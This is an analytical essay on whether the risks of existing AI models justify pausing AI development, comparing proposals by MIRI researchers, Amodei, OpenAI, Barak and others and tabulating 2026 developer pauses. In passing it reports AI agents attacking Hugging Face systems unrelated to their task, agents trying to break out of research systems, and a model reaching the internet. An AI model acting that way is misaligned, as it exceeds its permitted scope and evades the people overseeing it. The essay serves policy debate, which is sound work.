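Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that attackers might have capable models before defenders had secured all critical software. They also think that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. This is a good reason not to assume that continued progress will solve the problem, but it is also a reason to doubt that a halt would be enough, because more time helps little against attacks that are so hard to defend against.

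### When other developers keep training

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. Amodei opposes stopping development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

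The value of a six-month delay depends on its purpose. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) very small, so he thinks international agreement is probably essential. Six months would help companies that can fix their own software quickly, but developers behind the leaders would use that time to catch up.

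A halt that covered only the leading companies would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. Someone who is mainly worried about existing abilities therefore has more reason to limit training by companies slightly behind the frontier than by the leaders, at least if the companies behind plan to publish their models. Such a limit would slow the spread of existing abilities, and the argument for it doesn't depend on predicting new ones. But it would also protect the leading companies from competition and leave very few companies in control of the strongest models.

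Competition law may also treat an agreement between rival companies to slow down as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A government limit would avoid this problem and could also bind companies that don't want to slow down.

### What the main proposals assume about existing models

Most people who want to slow or stop development argue from what future models might do, and some explicitly accept existing models. The clearest case is the proposed agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI presented at the 2026 conference of IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which inspectors would monitor. Governments would track down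 AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in just over two years.

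People could keep using existing models under this agreement. Its main purpose is to prevent human extinction through a future AI that nobody can control, and Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current applications that they consider safe. But they say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, which would require more intrusive measures.

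They described the agreement in 2025, before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether either model meets their condition, since nobody has shown an existing model contributing to a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks either model meets it should consider the agreement too weak on existing models, even though it is very strict about new ones.

Amodei also argues mainly from the capabilities he expects future models to have. In September, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents were already willing to attack systems that had nothing to do with their task, and he predicts that later agents will be more capable of it. This gives developers a strong reason to correct the flaw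 before they make such agents more capable, but it supports a delay only until the flaw is corrected.

In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws to slow development instead. Mynavi News lists the proposed requirements for companies with models at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could stop training or use if a model reached a certain level of ability without matching protections. This power would also apply to existing models, so Amodei's proposal covers more of the existing risk than the IASEAI agreement, though its limits on training are much looser.

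*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed going more slowly on the day Amodei published his first essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, a company would have to show it had reliable protections for the next level of capability before moving up to it, but OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rule. The proposal would put a condition on new development but do little about the abilities of existing models.

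Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants much narrower limits. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that restrictions should address specific, measurable risks, and he opposes broad restrictions based on hypothetical ones. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, so he would put at least as much effort into giving defenders good tools as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biology, where he sees models' refusals as a way to gain time for other protections. He also worries that controls on advanced AI could concentrate power in a few people's hands.

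Barak's approach suits existing models better than future ones, because people can test what an existing model does. It works less well for dangers that developers should prevent before training, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. He could count a steady trend across existing models as a measurement, but that would allow much of the forecasting he wants to exclude.

Lifland would go furthest in the short term. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

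Some supporters of a pause would rather wait, because they hope more advanced AI could help with safety research during the pause and fear that the public would turn against pausing if an early attempt seemed unnecessary. People who want to pause now answer that organising a pause will take time, and that a first attempt would make a second one easier. The more harm existing models can already do, the less an early pause would look to the public like an overreaction. But this strengthens the case for pausing early only if there is a separate good reason to pause.

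One can also consistently fear new models while being fairly relaxed about present ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for a company racing to build superintelligence. His position is almost the reverse of the argument about existing models, and evidence that safeguards work well today would not refute it.

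### What developers actually paused in 2026

Developers' own decisions show how they have used these arguments when a pause cost them something.

| Developer and start | What stopped | What continued | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating |
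| OpenAI, September | Training and ordinary internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Attempts by AI agents to break out of its research systems | A research model's access to the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and the sale of existing models | Protection of weights and better alignment |

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that the danger of existing models can justify stopping some development. Both times, the company was responding to what models had already done, and it restricted running those models as well as training them. But both pauses were short and ended once the company judged its systems secure enough, so they don't support an open-ended halt.

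Anthropic's delay concerned a model that did not exist yet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company kept selling the models it had. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it held back the general release of some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Anthropic evidently considered its existing models acceptable with the right safeguards and access rules, and was more worried about the next one.

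Outside pressure may have contributed to the earlier pauses. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter about pacing the frontier, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. By early September, some people in the industry directly credited the letter for recent training pauses at both companies. That summer's incidents are at least as plausible an explanation, since OpenAI itself cited them.

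Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a pause delayed anything. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The blog finds the delay more credible because Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. It harshly criticizes Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because a company can make such a promise while confident that it will never have to act on it.

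Both developers have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, so these decisions probably reflect real concern. They are much weaker evidence that a voluntary pause would last if a rival were about to overtake the company. A company that decides when to stop, what counts as stopping and when it is safe to start again can always choose a pause that does it little harm. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its own staff, and these evaluators may eventually be able to check whether such a pause happened and whether the company used the time as promised.
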